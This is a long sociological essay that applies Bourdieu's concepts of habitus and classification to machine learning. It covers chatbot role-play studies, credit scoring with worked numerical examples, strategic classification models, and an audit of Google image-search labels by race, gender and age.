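Fourcade and Johns compare how people and machines learn and examine how each adapts to the other, which interests them more than whether a machine has a habitus. People and machines both need a constant supply of new experience, and both build up their picture of the world gradually, so earlier impressions affect how much later ones count. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, stock-management systems malfunctioned because people suddenly bought large quantities of toilet paper and hand sanitiser, which didn't resemble the purchases in the training data. Bourdieu described something similar in people whose dispositions outlast the conditions that formed them.

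Fourcade and Johns argue that social media users learn to make themselves easy for machines to learn from. Users look at records of their own behaviour and adjust what they do next. A walk, for example, becomes a way to add to a step count. Snapchat ranks a user's friendships, mostly by how often the friends interact in the app, and the ranking starts to define which friendships are real.

Suppose that the shop owner has become a boxing fan after months of boxing recommendations. Airoldi would trace the recommendations to dispositions the system acquired from earlier viewers, while Romele and Rodighiero would say that the platform put him in a cluster and shaped his desires to fit it. Fourcade and Johns would also ask what he has learned about the platform. Perhaps he avoids clicking on jazz, even when he is curious, because he knows that one click will bring many more jazz recommendations.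 The platform's record of his taste would then partly reflect his attempts to control what it shows him. Fourcade and Johns's account also assumes the least, since it holds whether or not "habitus" is the right word for software.

### Chatbots in the role of a hairdresser

If a language model has acquired dispositions from people's writing, its output should show traces of class. In *The sociocultural roots of artificial conversations*, Rama and Airoldi (2025) looked for these traces in 39 interviews with ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika. They asked the chatbots to play highly skilled professionals, blue-collar workers, humanities professors, construction workers, computer scientists and hairdressers, and questioned these characters about their lives and tastes.

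The lifestyles and tastes that the chatbots invented followed regular class patterns. Rama and Airoldi interpret these patterns as the models' habitus, but add that each product's design partly affected the results. This is plausible because a chatbot designed to be agreeable may give every character a cheerful interest in everything, which would blur the differences between a professor and a builder.

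The study is small. Its three chatbots and six occupations make 18 combinations, with about two interviews for each if they were spread evenly. That is enough to show that such patterns occur, but not to compare the chatbots with confidence.

When a chatbot plays someone with a particular occupation, it shows which tastes the model associates with that occupation. Similarly, an actor who plays a hairdresser shows what he thinks hairdressers are like. His performance is poor evidence about real hairdressers, and it doesn't show his own tastes. Rama and Airoldi's interviews suggest that language models encode the kind of common ranking of tastes that Larsen and Jæger found among Danes. But using a ranking that everyone shares doesn't reveal one's own social position.

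The models may also exaggerate the associations. Stuff (2025) compares 240 telephone conversations between Chinese family members with dialogues simulated by ChatGPT. The simulated relatives were plausible but stereotypical, while the real ones interrupted, joked and wandered off the subject. A simulated hairdresser may likewise be more typical of hairdressers than any real one. Putting Rama and Airoldi's questions to real hairdressers and professors would test this. If the real groups' answers overlapped more than the simulated groups' answers, the models would be exaggerating class differences.

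A researcher who has just asked a chatbot to play a construction worker could also easily hear one in an ambiguous answer. Depounti and Natale (2025), in *Decoding Artificial Sociality*, their introduction to a journal issue on the subject, say that machines create only an illusion of sociality, which prompts people to project social meanings onto them. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, warn of the risks when users attribute social roles and other parts of a social identity to chatbots. Readers who didn't know which occupation the chatbot was playing could test for such projection by trying to guess the occupation from the transcript.

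But projection can't be the whole explanation. If a model's answers about music differ depending on whether the prompt mentions a professor or a builder, that difference is in the text, whoever reads it. Depounti and Natale's argument does cast doubt on inferring from such patterns that the model is a social being with tastes of its own.

### Does a model have a position, a stake or a body?

The Roman chatbot came fairly close to having a social position, since everything it learned came from one neighbourhood. A large language model has learned from text by professors, builders and people pretending to be either, and it can write as a professor in one sentence and as a hairdresser in the next. The classically trained musician who joins a jazz band can't switch like that, because her training stays with her.

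A defender of machine habitus could answer that the model's default voice, used when nobody has asked for a character, is more revealing. Fine-tuning gives that voice a fairly steady manner. If it tends to recommend novels over romance comics and to write like an office worker with a degree, it resembles people in one part of social space more than people in others. But the model doesn't occupy a position there, since it has no salary, parents or diploma. Its manner can also change overnight if the developer retrains it, whereas habitus is supposed to last. Cavalcante Silva mentions the old criticism that Bourdieu made habitus look as if it hardly changes, which fits people better than software.

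Algorithms have no stake in their judgements, which is a more serious problem for the analogy. In Bourdieu's account, people usually have something to gain from theirs. A loan model loses nothing when a borrower defaults, although the lender loses money. Training a model to score well can make it look self-interested, but the developer chose the score and receives the money. *A Sociological Eye on AI* (Solaroli and Garzonio, 2026), a review of recent research, reports that scholars increasingly describe the agency of these systems as spread across data, designers, institutions and users. It quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who calls this a form of agency "defined by human purposes".

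Bourdieu also thought that habitus is in the body. Romele and Rodighiero recall Bourdieu's early article on the peasants of his home region, in which an old villager described how men used to walk with bowed legs and bent arms, as if they were holding a scythe. Townspeople could tell at a glance from that walk what a man did for a living. A photo-labelling program has no body, but Romele and Rodighiero reason that since habitus shows itself only in what people do, researchers may study a machine's dispositions through its outputs.

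The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave the best-known version of the objection from the body. From the 1960s on, he argued that computers would never match human intelligence, because people rely on tacit skills and a sense of context that they can't put into rules. Machines have since learned to translate, recognise images and hold conversations, which counts heavily against his prediction. Fourcade and Johns reply on other grounds, arguing that people's bodily capacities develop only through relations with their surroundings, which now include machines, so it makes little sense to treat human and machine learning as opposites. This is a good reason to study the two together, but it doesn't answer the objection that machines have no bodies.

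Machines' lack of consciousness is a weak objection to applying the concept of habitus to them. In Bourdieu's theory, habitus mostly works without reflection, so it is hard to exclude machines for failing to reflect. Airoldi concedes that machines have no consciousness or meaningful understanding of reality, but says that they still help to reproduce society.

So the analogy works for dispositions but not for position or stake, which people have to supply. Airoldi reaches a similar conclusion in a passage that Rödl quotes. He locates the power behind digital life in "the hierarchical culture sedimented within" the code and elsewhere, and says that culture comes from the goals of owners and creators and from the habits and prejudices of trainers.

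### Can a listener place the makers?

If a model's position comes from people, its judgements might reveal who those people are. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) tested a similar idea. The researchers asked a range of popular models to describe many politically relevant people in the six official languages of the United Nations, then identified the moral assessments in the answers.

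Models from different parts of the world judged these people differently. American models differed significantly over progressive values, in line with popular ideas about their developers' politics. Chinese models divided into those with an international focus and those with a domestic one. The researchers concluded that a model's ideological stance "appears to reflect the worldview of its creators".

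Two of their findings make that conclusion less certain. The same model gave different assessments in different languages. The same people created it, so their worldview can't be the only source of those assessments, and the text available in each language is an obvious alternative. The division among Chinese models also suggests that companies adapt to the market they serve. A developer may produce a model that praises a politician because the staff admire him, because customers do, or because a regulator might object to anything else. Similarly, the teacher dislikes the covers band's music but says that the band could annoy the neighbours. Her remark shows what she needs from the shop owner, and a listener would be mistaken to take it for her taste.

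"Creators" is also a broad word that covers shareholders, engineers, paid annotators and everyone whose writing went into the training data. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya use habitus to explain Google's labels, which raises the same question of whose habitus it is. Comparing finished products can't answer it, because companies in different countries differ in nearly all of these respects at once. A better experiment would train two copies of the same model, one on teachers' ratings of its answers and the other on shop owners' ratings, under identical guidelines. If the copies then judged a covers band differently, the raters' social position would have influenced the model. Repeating the experiment with stricter guidelines would show whether a company can prevent that influence, as the annotation companies in Sofia and Buenos Aires try to do.

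Even a clear result would identify the makers' social position less precisely than a remark identifies a speaker's. Someone who hears the teacher call the band "vulgar" can guess at her schooling and perhaps her parents'. Someone who reads a model's description of a politician might guess the country where the developer is based or the customers it hopes to win, but not the engineers' upbringing. The developer can also change the description by retraining the model or rewriting its instructions, whereas the teacher can learn not to say the word but would find it much harder to stop hearing the band as vulgar.

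## What changes for people when a machine classifies them

The shop owner scored 577 points on the lender's scale, three fewer than he needed for a loan. A difference that small between him and the teacher would hardly affect how a fête committee treated them. A score can affect him more, because firms use it to decide what to offer him and at what price, and their offers influence his next score.

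In *Classification Situations*, an article first published in 2013, Fourcade and Healy (2017) define a classification situation as the position that a market's scores and categories give a person, insofar as it affects that person's chances in life. They adapted the term from Max Weber, for whom people shared a class situation if the same things, such as property or skills, determined their chances in a market.

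American lenders once refused to lend in whole neighbourhoods, usually because of the residents' race, a practice known as redlining. Credit scores let them accept more people and charge each according to estimated risk. Between 1989 and 2007, the share of the poorest fifth of American households with a bank account rose from 56% to 75%. Payday lenders, which advance money against the next wage at annual rates above 400%, grew from 2,000 shops in 1996 to 23,600 in 2007. Because their customers need a bank account, wider access to banking gave them more people to lend to. *Criminal Records as Classification Situations* applies the concept of classification situations to criminal records, and challenges the common view that a record simply shuts people out.

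### How three points become fifty-eight

Suppose the lender stops refusing people below 580 and charges them higher interest instead. (The numbers are again invented.) The teacher and the shop owner each borrow 10,000 francs for a year. She pays 6%, or 600 francs, and he pays 16%, or 1,600.

He puts the extra 1,000 francs on his credit card. He already owed 1,000 on a card with a limit of 4,000, so he now uses 50% of his limit instead of 25%. The lender has updated its rule and now subtracts one point for every percentage point this share rises. A year later, both borrowers gain 8 points for another year in work, so she has 588 points and he has 577 + 8 − 25 = 560.

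The bank that issued his card then lowers the limit of every customer with a score below 570, and his falls to 2,500 francs. He has borrowed nothing more, but the 2,000 francs he already owes are now 80% of his limit, so he loses another 30 points and ends up at 530.

On this scale, every additional 50 points doubles the odds of repayment, so his estimated chance of default has risen from 5.2% to 9.5%, while the teacher's has fallen to 4.5%. His insurer uses the same score and charges customers below 550 a fifth more, so insuring the shop now costs him 3,600 francs a year instead of 3,000. When he applies to renew the loan, he has higher bills and a worse score than when he first applied.

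By now the lender's estimate may well be accurate, because higher bills make it harder to repay. If he defaults, the lender's records will include one more business owner who scored below 580 and failed to pay, and its program will learn from that. A researcher could measure how much of the damage the classification itself causes by comparing people who scored just above 580 with those just below it. The two groups were almost alike beforehand, so a large difference in later defaults would come mainly from how the lender treated them. Fourcade and Healy cite economists who found that payday loans and similar services trap borrowers in debt and lead to more bankruptcies.

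Good scores bring further advantages. Lenders compete for people like the teacher. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve's cheap money almost exclusively helped Americans with high scores, because banks would lend only to them.

Although the example uses francs, it describes the United States better than France. Many countries with larger welfare states had no private credit-reporting companies, and France had about 0.17 credit cards per adult, compared with 5.2 in the United States.

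Bourdieu's theory would not have predicted the gap between these two borrowers, who began with similar amounts of capital. Fourcade and Healy accept that credit scores arose in a society already divided by race, education and income, but they argue that scoring also creates new inequalities. The example shows how this could happen, but not how much of the inequality in any real credit market began this way.

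### Scores made of categories

The bank turned a continuous score into a category by drawing a line at 570, and being in that category then lowered the shop owner's score. Fourcade and Healy (2017), in *Categories All the Way Down*, argue that such cycles are typical. People cut scores into categories, come to treat the categories as real kinds of person or organisation, and use them to calculate new scores. After a few rounds, it is hard to trace where the scores and categories came from.

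One of their examples is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *US News & World Report*. The ranking combines students' test scores and grades with spending and a survey that asks deans, lawyers and judges about each school's reputation. The people who answer the survey may well have read last year's ranking, so a school's old rank can affect its reputation score and therefore its new rank. Schools concentrate on whatever the formula counts, and consultants sell them advice on how to do it.

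Sociologists disagree about whether a score classifies people at all. In *Comment and Reply*, a 2025 exchange with Fourcade and colleagues, Rogers Brubaker argues that classification requires lasting categories that people recognise, such as "woman" or "Catholic". A score only places someone on a scale, and each lender sets its own cutoffs. Fannie Mae, which buys American mortgages, has six minimum scores, from 620 to 720, for one kind of loan application. Hardly anyone will build an identity around such a cutoff. Brubaker adds that scores sort people by their behaviour, whereas the older categories sorted them by what they are.

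Fourcade and Healy reply that scores and categories are two ways of presenting the same information. They use a table of car accidents in which 996 women who drove in cities without a seat belt were injured and 7,287 were not, a ratio of 0.137. An insurer can list that number once for the group or assign it to each woman as her personal score. They also doubt that scores measure only behaviour. In 2008, banks cut credit card limits, and many Americans' scores dropped even though they had done nothing differently.

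Their mathematical point is correct, but it helps only someone who has the table. The insurer can convert between the group and the score. A woman who knows only that her number is 0.137 can't work out which group she belongs to, or that she belongs to one. Brubaker's distinction therefore matters for the people being scored, even though it makes no mathematical difference.

### Is a good record a form of capital?

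In *The Ordinal Society* (2024), Fourcade and Healy extend their argument from credit to society in general and add a new kind of capital, eigencapital, to Bourdieu's list. In *The digitalizing process*, part of a symposium on the book, Chorev (2025) understands eigencapital as a single, still emerging ranking that would cover all of a person's dealings with the digital economy. She asks who would want such a ranking, since a credit card company and a university need to know different things about an applicant. She also sees little sign of a move towards a single ranking outside China.

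In their reply, Fourcade and Healy say they never predicted a single score for everyone. They describe eigencapital as a profile, built from a person's data, that determines how easily automated systems give that person services and favourable treatment. A credit score is part of eigencapital, but represents it as poorly as one diploma represents someone's cultural capital.

The book's playful line about "one score that will bind them all" made the misunderstanding easy. The clarification also makes the concept harder to test. If eigencapital can take the form of many scores that different firms read differently, it is unclear what would count as having a lot of it. One test would be whether landlords, employers and border officials also treat people with good credit scores better, after allowing for income. If they do, it makes sense to speak of one resource rather than many separate scores.

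Chorev also objects that Bourdieu was interested in how people convert one kind of capital into another, as when the newly rich send their children to elite schools, and that adding the kinds together hides this. She would rather know how an influencer turns popularity into money. Fourcade and Healy agree that this is a good question and suggest that digital capital converts more easily because it is already a number. Sociologists had to estimate the worth of a cultivated accent from outside, but an advertiser and an influencer can negotiate a price from the follower count, though the platform decides what is counted.

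Two other contributors to the symposium question how far scoring has spread. Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra points out that middle-class Mexicans and Brazilians use smartphones and have credit scores, but have no direct equivalent of Credit Karma, a service that helps people track their scores. Greta Krippner notes that insurers still set most prices by categories such as age, gender and marital status, despite much talk of devices that monitor how each customer drives. Fourcade and Healy concede that countries differ, but say the insurance industry is catching up fast.

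### Who can see whom

When the teacher called the covers band vulgar, the shop owner heard the word, knew who had said it and could guess why. When the lender gives him 577 points, he may learn the number, but not the scoring rule or who wrote it. When the advertiser profiles him, he doesn't even know that anyone has judged him. This is a problem for Bourdieu's formula because the shop owner is still classified but has lost most of what he would need to classify his classifier in return.

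Before credit scoring, borrowers could see more of how they were judged. A loan officer met them in person and assessed their looks, manner and conversation, along with local gossip. The French sociologist Jeanne Lazarus calls this meeting the trial of credit. Applicants could dress well for it, and they could also judge the officer, for instance as a snob. But officers relied on their opinions of various "social types", and seeing who had turned him down was little consolation to a Black applicant in 1960. American authorities endorsed scoring in the 1970s partly because they hoped it would end racial discrimination.

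Fourcade and Healy argue that market classifications are more tangible than the ones Bourdieu studied, because firms buy and sell them, but also harder to grasp, because the calculations behind them are impersonal and confidential.

*Categories All the Way Down* takes three causes of this opacity from the sociologist Jenna Burrell: companies keep their methods secret, most people lack the skills to understand them, and some machine-learning systems are too complicated for anyone to follow. Somebody could explain the result in the first two cases, but perhaps nobody could in the third. When Google's image-recognition software labelled Black people as gorillas, the company could not correct that error within the system, so it stopped the software from applying the word "gorilla" to any photograph.

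Some people know more than others about how they are classified. In a 2009 American survey, 56% of people with incomes above $75,000 had obtained a copy of their credit report, compared with 18% of those below $25,000. Fourcade and Healy argue that mainstream credit offers poor people so little that checking their scores is often pointless. They reject the explanation that poor people simply know less about finance.

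### Exclusion that nobody feels

Threadgold asks how people can experience symbolic violence when they "neither see nor sense" how or why a system excludes them. Bourdieu's theory assumes that people share the ranking that puts them low, as the caretaker does, even if they don't notice the violence.

If an advertiser shows a cheap loan to the teacher but not to the caretaker, the caretaker loses an opportunity but draws no conclusion about himself, because he doesn't know the loan exists. Calling this symbolic violence stretches Bourdieu's term, since nobody has persuaded the caretaker of anything. Surveys such as Atkinson's, which asked Americans whether others would look down on their tastes, can't detect this kind of exclusion.

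Symbolic violence can return when people see the results of a classification but not its causes. Fourcade and Healy quote a laundromat co-owner whom the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh interviewed. He compared applying to banks with being beaten, then said he wouldn't lend himself money either, given his credit. He had accepted the lender's verdict without needing to know how the lender reached it.

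Fourcade and Healy also draw on focus groups that the Center for Responsible Lending held in 2010 with users of payday loans and similar services. White participants were more likely to be outraged, and some compared the loans to slavery. Black participants more often called payday lending fair or necessary, and some sympathised with the lenders. They explain this with Bourdieu's idea that people develop a taste for what they can't avoid. But one Black participant gave the sensible reason that payday lenders take a risk on people without checking their credit. Someone whom banks routinely refuse may understand their situation and still prefer a lender that accepts them.

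Threadgold's best evidence on hidden classification comes from research by Skeggs and Yuill, who studied how Facebook tracked its users. Facebook tracked one participant, Laura, a prominent and regular user with a dense network of influential contacts, for more than twelve hours a day. It showed little interest in another, Belle, whose data on age, welfare, spending, finances and health marked her as low-value. In Threadgold's terms, the algorithms had identified her as "waste", a kind of profile that automated exchanges sell to debt companies and cheap supermarkets.

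Belle's case suggests that being ignored by platforms can be a disadvantage if the firms that want to reach her are mostly the ones that sell debt. People usually worry about the opposite, that platforms watch them too much. Two women's cases can't show how common this disadvantage is, and Facebook had more to track about Laura because she used it heavily. A stronger test would compare rich and poor users who spend the same time online. The pattern may reverse when the state does the watching, since Fourcade and Healy say in the symposium that poor people's dependence on public benefits exposes them to more intrusive surveillance.

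Threadgold's examples of lenders that use taste, Creditvidya and Lenddo, are weaker, and on their own they give little support to the broader argument of *Bourdieu Works for the Bank*. In his slides, he cites no document from either company and doesn't say how much a song or a concert ticket changed anyone's chances of a loan. The evidence that lenders use payment records is much firmer. The company behind the FICO score says that lenders use it in 90% of American lending decisions. Standard credit scores depend on how people repay, how much of their available credit they use and how long they have had credit, so the shop owner has more reason to worry about his card balance than his playlists.

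### Guessing the rules

People who can't see the rules can still try to guess them. Newspapers, banks and consultants tell Americans how to raise their credit scores. Threadgold mentions businesses that teach job applicants to write CVs that hiring software will favour, and wonders whether this is a new form of cultural capital. According to Fourcade and Healy, some fraudulent lenders use the scoring rules against their customers. Just before negotiating a loan, they make many unnecessary credit inquiries about the customer to lower the customer's score and justify a higher rate.

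Computer scientists study this kind of behaviour under the name strategic classification. In the usual model, a lender announces a rule, and applicants then decide whether to change the attributes it uses. An accepted applicant gains the value of acceptance minus the cost of any change, so nobody spends more on changing than acceptance is worth.

Suppose a loan is worth 1,000 francs to every applicant, and applicants with a true score of 580 or more will repay it while the rest will not. Applicants can buy extra points by paying someone to tidy their paperwork, which doesn't make them any more likely to repay. People who employ an accountant pay 20 francs a point, and everyone else pays 50. Those with an accountant will therefore buy up to 50 points, and the others up to 20.

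If the lender could treat the groups separately, it would set a threshold of 630 for people with accountants and 600 for people without, and make no mistakes. But it has to use one threshold for everyone. If it chooses 610, people with accountants need a true score of only 560, so the lender accepts some who will not repay. People without accountants need 590, so it turns away those with true scores between 580 and 589, who would have repaid.

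Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, proved that this happens in general. When one group can adapt more easily than another, the only errors that any threshold worth choosing can make are accepting unqualified people from the group that adapts more easily and rejecting qualified people from the other group. This is true even if the lender is unprejudiced and knows exactly how hard it is for each group to adapt. Adapting may take money, time, effort or anything else that burdens one group more.

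Hu and colleagues also found cases in which subsidizing the group with high costs leaves both groups worse off. Suppose the lender wants to avoid losing good customers, so it sets its threshold at 600 and rejects nobody who would repay. An applicant with a true score of 595 and no accountant has to buy 5 points, for 250 francs. The lender then offers to pay half the costs of applicants without accountants. They can now afford up to 40 points, so the lender can raise its threshold to 620 without losing any good customers. The same applicant now needs 25 points and pays 625 francs for them, even with the subsidy. People with accountants also have to buy more points, and some of them no longer get a loan. Only the lender gains, provided that it saves more on bad loans than it spends on the subsidy.

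The model assumes applicants know the rule. When they have to guess it, another inequality appears, because some have friends in banking and others rely on rumours. The model also treats every change as a trick, although some people raise their scores by paying off debts.

In *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025) model unqualified loan applicants, who can either fake a better application or, with more effort, improve their finances, and lenders, who choose between lenient, moderate and strict thresholds. Both sides gradually move towards whatever has worked well. In the basic version, lenders tend to become strict, and even good applicants end up putting effort into looking better than they should need to. Detecting fakes more reliably helps, as does recourse, which means telling rejected applicants what they could change to qualify. With strict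 lenders and recourse, the model can cycle, with applicants improving, lenders relaxing, applicants starting to fake, and lenders becoming strict again. Retraining the algorithm faster can make things worse by leading to a state where faking prevails.

The borrowers here are simulated, and real ones may be slower or more honest. The results still suggest that secrecy is a poor defence against gaming if it also keeps honest applicants from improving. Recourse also has limits. The lender could tell the shop owner that he loses 35 points for living off his own business, but the owner could act on this only by giving up the shop.

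### Taking the classifier to court

Some people respond by challenging the rule. Krippner and the sociologist Daniel Hirschman argue in *Comment and Reply* that scores make it harder for people to do this together. Young, unmarried women whom an insurer groups together know what they have in common, but people with the same credit score may have it for different reasons. The teacher has 580 points because she has spent ten years in her job and rents her flat, but someone who has spent five years in their job and owns their home would also have 580.

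Krippner and Hirschman draw their evidence from American campaigns against sex discrimination. The National Organization for Women sued car insurers in Pennsylvania over their prices and lost, but the state's regulators later banned pricing by gender. The organisation also planned legal action over credit, but dropped it after lenders adopted scoring, because the problem had "slipped from view". Congress had also just banned sex discrimination in lending, which might explain the decision equally well. Krippner and Hirschman reply that scoring allowed the discrimination to continue in another form. They also concede that people share the experience of being refused credit, and that "subprime borrowers" could in principle organise.

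People can contest even a hidden classification, as they did with Facebook's "ethnic affinity" categories. Facebook inferred these categories from behaviour such as the music users liked, and let advertisers choose audiences by them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that advertisers could do this even for rental homes. Civil rights groups took legal action, and in a 2019 settlement Facebook removed the option for housing and other sensitive areas. Users could hardly have started this dispute themselves, because they can't notice an advertisement they are never shown, so journalists had to find the categories first. The categories also corresponded to groups that already had organisations and legal rights, unlike a segment such as "aspiring luxury drivers", and this helped the challenge.

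Barbara Kiviat found that insurance regulators and the public distrusted the use of credit scores to price car insurance, even though the scores predict claims. They were more willing to accept the use of data on how someone drives. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 includes a right to an explanation of automated decisions. An explanation would give the shop owner something specific to dispute, but he would still need the time and confidence to dispute it.

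### What is left of the loop

Machine classification strengthens one link in Bourdieu's loop, the effect of a judgement on someone's position. The teacher's remark changed her prospects only because a doctor liked it, whereas the shop owner's score raised his bills without anyone forming an opinion of him. People's conditions also still shape their dispositions, as the laundromat owner's view of his own credit suggests.

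When a machine classifies people, they are less able to judge their classifier in return. The shop owner can call the teacher a snob, and she may mind. With the lender, he can mostly just try to supply better numbers, and how easily he can do that depends on the capital he already has. People still object, but they usually need a journalist, a lawyer or a regulator to show them what they are objecting to.

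Bourdieu's theory has least to offer on losses that people never notice. If a man has never seen the better offers, asking about his feelings or tastes would reveal little, so researchers would have to follow his money and opportunities over time. They would also have to identify the people who chose the rule, who are part of what Burrell and Fourcade call the "coding elite", because he can't do so himself.

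## An audit that turned Google's image search on technology executives

Google's search by image used to return a short label for a photograph, above links and similar pictures. It labelled a photograph of an African woman in traditional dress "most black women in the world". Cases like this led Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya (2021), in *Beyond Algorithmic Bias*, to collect the labels that Google returned for thousands of faces. They then submitted pictures of 18 current and former heads of large technology companies.

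### Studying up

Anthropologists have mostly studied people with less power than themselves. In 1972 the American anthropologist Laura Nader urged them to study the powerful too, which she called studying up. This is harder because a bank or a ministry can refuse a researcher access. Research on algorithms has a further difficulty. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya cite Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, who argue that the institutions behind much of the research on data ethics have yet to be studied critically themselves.

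In *Studying up*, Barabas, Doyle and colleagues (2020) applied Nader's idea to the risk scores that American courts use before trial. These scores typically estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date (a "failure to appear"). Quartz, which reported on the study, said that over half a million people were in American jails without a conviction or sentence. The study shifted the question from the defendants to the people with authority in the courts.

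*The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process*, an unsigned document that matches their case study, describes how university researchers built a risk score for judges. The researchers replaced "failure to appear" with "failure to adhere", which they defined as a judge violating the US Constitution by setting unaffordable bail without due process. In the jurisdiction they studied, a judge must decide on bail within 24 hours of an arrest and review the decision if the person is still in jail 24 hours later. The researchers therefore counted any decision that kept someone in jail for more than 48 hours as a failure.

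The researchers took their data from an earlier study of bail decisions, which the state had paused because it thought asking questions about judges was too politically risky. Courts collect details such as age, marital status and education about people charged with crimes, but not about judges, so the researchers looked up the judges' details online. They then picked the most predictive features, tried several kinds of model and kept the best one.

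According to *The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process*, this model scored 79% on a standard measure called ROC AUC. This means that, given one decision that led to a long detention and one that did not, the model assigns the first a higher risk 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The document compares this score with 66.4% for the Public Safety Assessment and 65% for COMPAS, two scores that courts apply to defendants. The comparison is weak because the COMPAS figure is for accuracy, not ROC AUC, and because it may be easier to predict who will stay in jail after a bail decision than who will miss a hearing.

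The judge score is more useful as a lesson about definitions, because these researchers had to decide what counts as a bad judge, just as the lender had to decide what counts as a bad borrower. A judge could object that holding someone for 49 hours is not always unconstitutional. A defendant could object just as reasonably that "failure to appear" puts a person whose bus broke down in the same category as one who fled. But the defendant's score can influence a decision about his freedom, while no institution acts on the judge's. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) studies judges more conventionally, examining how they use defendants' scores amid bureaucratic, legal and political demands.

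### Labels for 24,100 photographs

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya began with 24,100 photographs from UTKFace, a collection of internet pictures of people aged 0 to 116. They submitted each photograph twice, once in its original form and once cropped to the face, making 48,200 requests. An automated, anonymous browser uploaded the pictures from a German internet address and saved the labels.

Google returned 17,944 different labels, including "old lady on beach", "happy african with laptop" and "Italian actors over 50". About 14% contained a celebrity's name, 7% a racial or ethnic term and 4% an age. Most were in English, but 10% of the labels for Asian people were in Chinese. For a group called "other", which included people of Latin American origin, 6% were in Spanish. One common label for Black people was "Frisur", German for hairstyle, probably because of the German address.

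To measure how varied each group's labels were, the researchers used entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of a group's pictures that received a particular label, and the sum runs over all the group's labels. If every woman in a group is labelled "girl", p is 1 and the entropy is 0. If half the men are labelled "gentleman", a quarter "nerd" and a quarter "singing", the entropy is 1.04 with natural logarithms.

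| Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya | Entropy, men | Entropy, women | Gender agrees, men | Gender agrees, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.9 | 5.6 | 98% | 98% |
| Black | 5.6 | 5.5 | 93% | 97% |
| Indian | 5.27 | 5.27 | 92% | 98% |
| Asian | 4.9 | not given | 88% | 97% |
| Other | 5.0 | 4.7 | not given | not given |

If these figures also use natural logarithms, the labels for white men were as varied as a set of 365 equally common labels, compared with 270 for white women and 110 for women in the "other" group.

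Some of this difference may come from the number of pictures in each group. If every picture received a different label, a group of 100 pictures would have an entropy of 4.6 and a group of 1,000 would have an entropy of 6.9, even though Google treated both the same way. White people are the largest group in UTKFace, followed by Black, Indian and Asian people, and the entropies fall in nearly the same order. The researchers could have checked this by drawing equal numbers of pictures from each group. The abstract of the 2021 version says that Google gave white men "more diverse and positive descriptions". In the journal version, Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya (2023) claim only that the descriptions were more positive.

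If there are about as many white men as white women, equal samples would not explain the difference between them. But that difference is small compared with the gaps between racial groups, and the researchers report no margin of error for it.

The two columns on the right cover labels that mention a gender, and show how often that gender matched the entry in UTKFace. Google's labels matched for almost all women, but Google labelled 12% of the Asian men as female, compared with 2% of the white men. The UTKFace entries are guesses by another program, DEX, which a person then checked. The columns therefore show how often Google agreed with these corrected guesses, and nobody had asked the people in the photographs their gender. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya acknowledge this problem, and add that the racial categories came from whoever built the program and that its two genders leave out non-binary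 people.

### Who gets called beautiful, smart or human

The researchers next examined 39 adjectives, such as "beautiful", "smart" and "rich", to see whom Google applied them to. They fitted a logistic regression, which in this case gives each adjective its own equation:

log(odds) = β₀ + β₁·age + β₂·female + β₃·Black + β₄·Asian + β₅·Indian + β₆·other

The odds compare the adjective with all the labels outside the list. "Female", "Black" and the rest are 1 if they apply to a person and 0 if they don't, so a white man has zeros for all of them. The researchers deliberately made white men the baseline, as part of studying up.

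For "beautiful", β₀ is −7.51, each year of age subtracts 0.01, being female adds 2.72 and being Black adds 1.69. At age 30, a white man's total is −7.81, which means odds of about 4 to 10,000. A white woman's odds are 62 to 10,000, and a Black woman's are 334 to 10,000. The last figure combines the separate effects of being Black and being female. The model has no term for being both, so it can't capture any effect specific to Black women.

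By the same calculation, women had about a fifth of men's odds of "smart" and about half their odds of "good". Asian people had 0.4 times white people's odds of "rich". Black people had 2.7 times white people's odds of "bad" and 2.9 times their odds of "human". Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya interpret the result for "human" to mean that the system took the humanity of white people for granted. They found superlatives such as "hottest hong kong women" for people who were not white, but none that mentioned white people.

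The difference for "beautiful" is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but some of the other results are less secure. The model tests 39 adjectives against six characteristics, which makes 234 comparisons. About 12 of these would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance even if Google ignored race, gender and age. Several adjectives were also very rare. The model gives a 30-year-old white man odds of only 6 to 10,000 of being called "smart", so a few pictures could change the result.

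The summary of the results doesn't always match the figures in the appendix. The summary lists Black people as less likely to be called "kind" and more likely to be called "slim", Asian people as more likely to be called "sad", and Indian people as less likely to be called "good". None of these four differences is statistically significant in the appendix. The appendix does show a significant link between "sad" and Indian people, which the summary omits.

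The results also only partly support the claim that Google's labels made non-white people look exotic. Random samples of pictures labelled "hot" mostly showed women who were not white. But in the regression, Asian people had less than half the odds that white people had of being labelled "hot", Indian people had about twice the odds, and Black people's odds did not differ significantly from white people's.

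### Eighteen executives, ten stills each

For the second part of the audit, Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya chose nine men and nine women who were or had been founders, presidents or top executives of technology companies. The men included Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Tim Cook of Apple and Sundar Pichai of Google. The women included Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook, Safra Catz of Oracle, Amy Hood of Microsoft and Susan Wojcicki of YouTube. The researchers reasoned that these people decide which algorithms their companies use, and so are "the actual human classifiers of the world". They cited Bourdieu's 1987 lecture for the idea that classifiers are also classified.

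If Google had already indexed a picture, it identified the person by name, so the researchers used stills from YouTube videos instead. They took ten of each executive, which gave them 180 pictures that Google had not indexed.

| Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya | Nine men | Nine women |
|---|---|---|
| Different labels | 45 | 13 |
| Most common labels | "gentleman" (30%) | "blond" or "girl" (81%) |
| Person or profession recognised | 22% | 6% |

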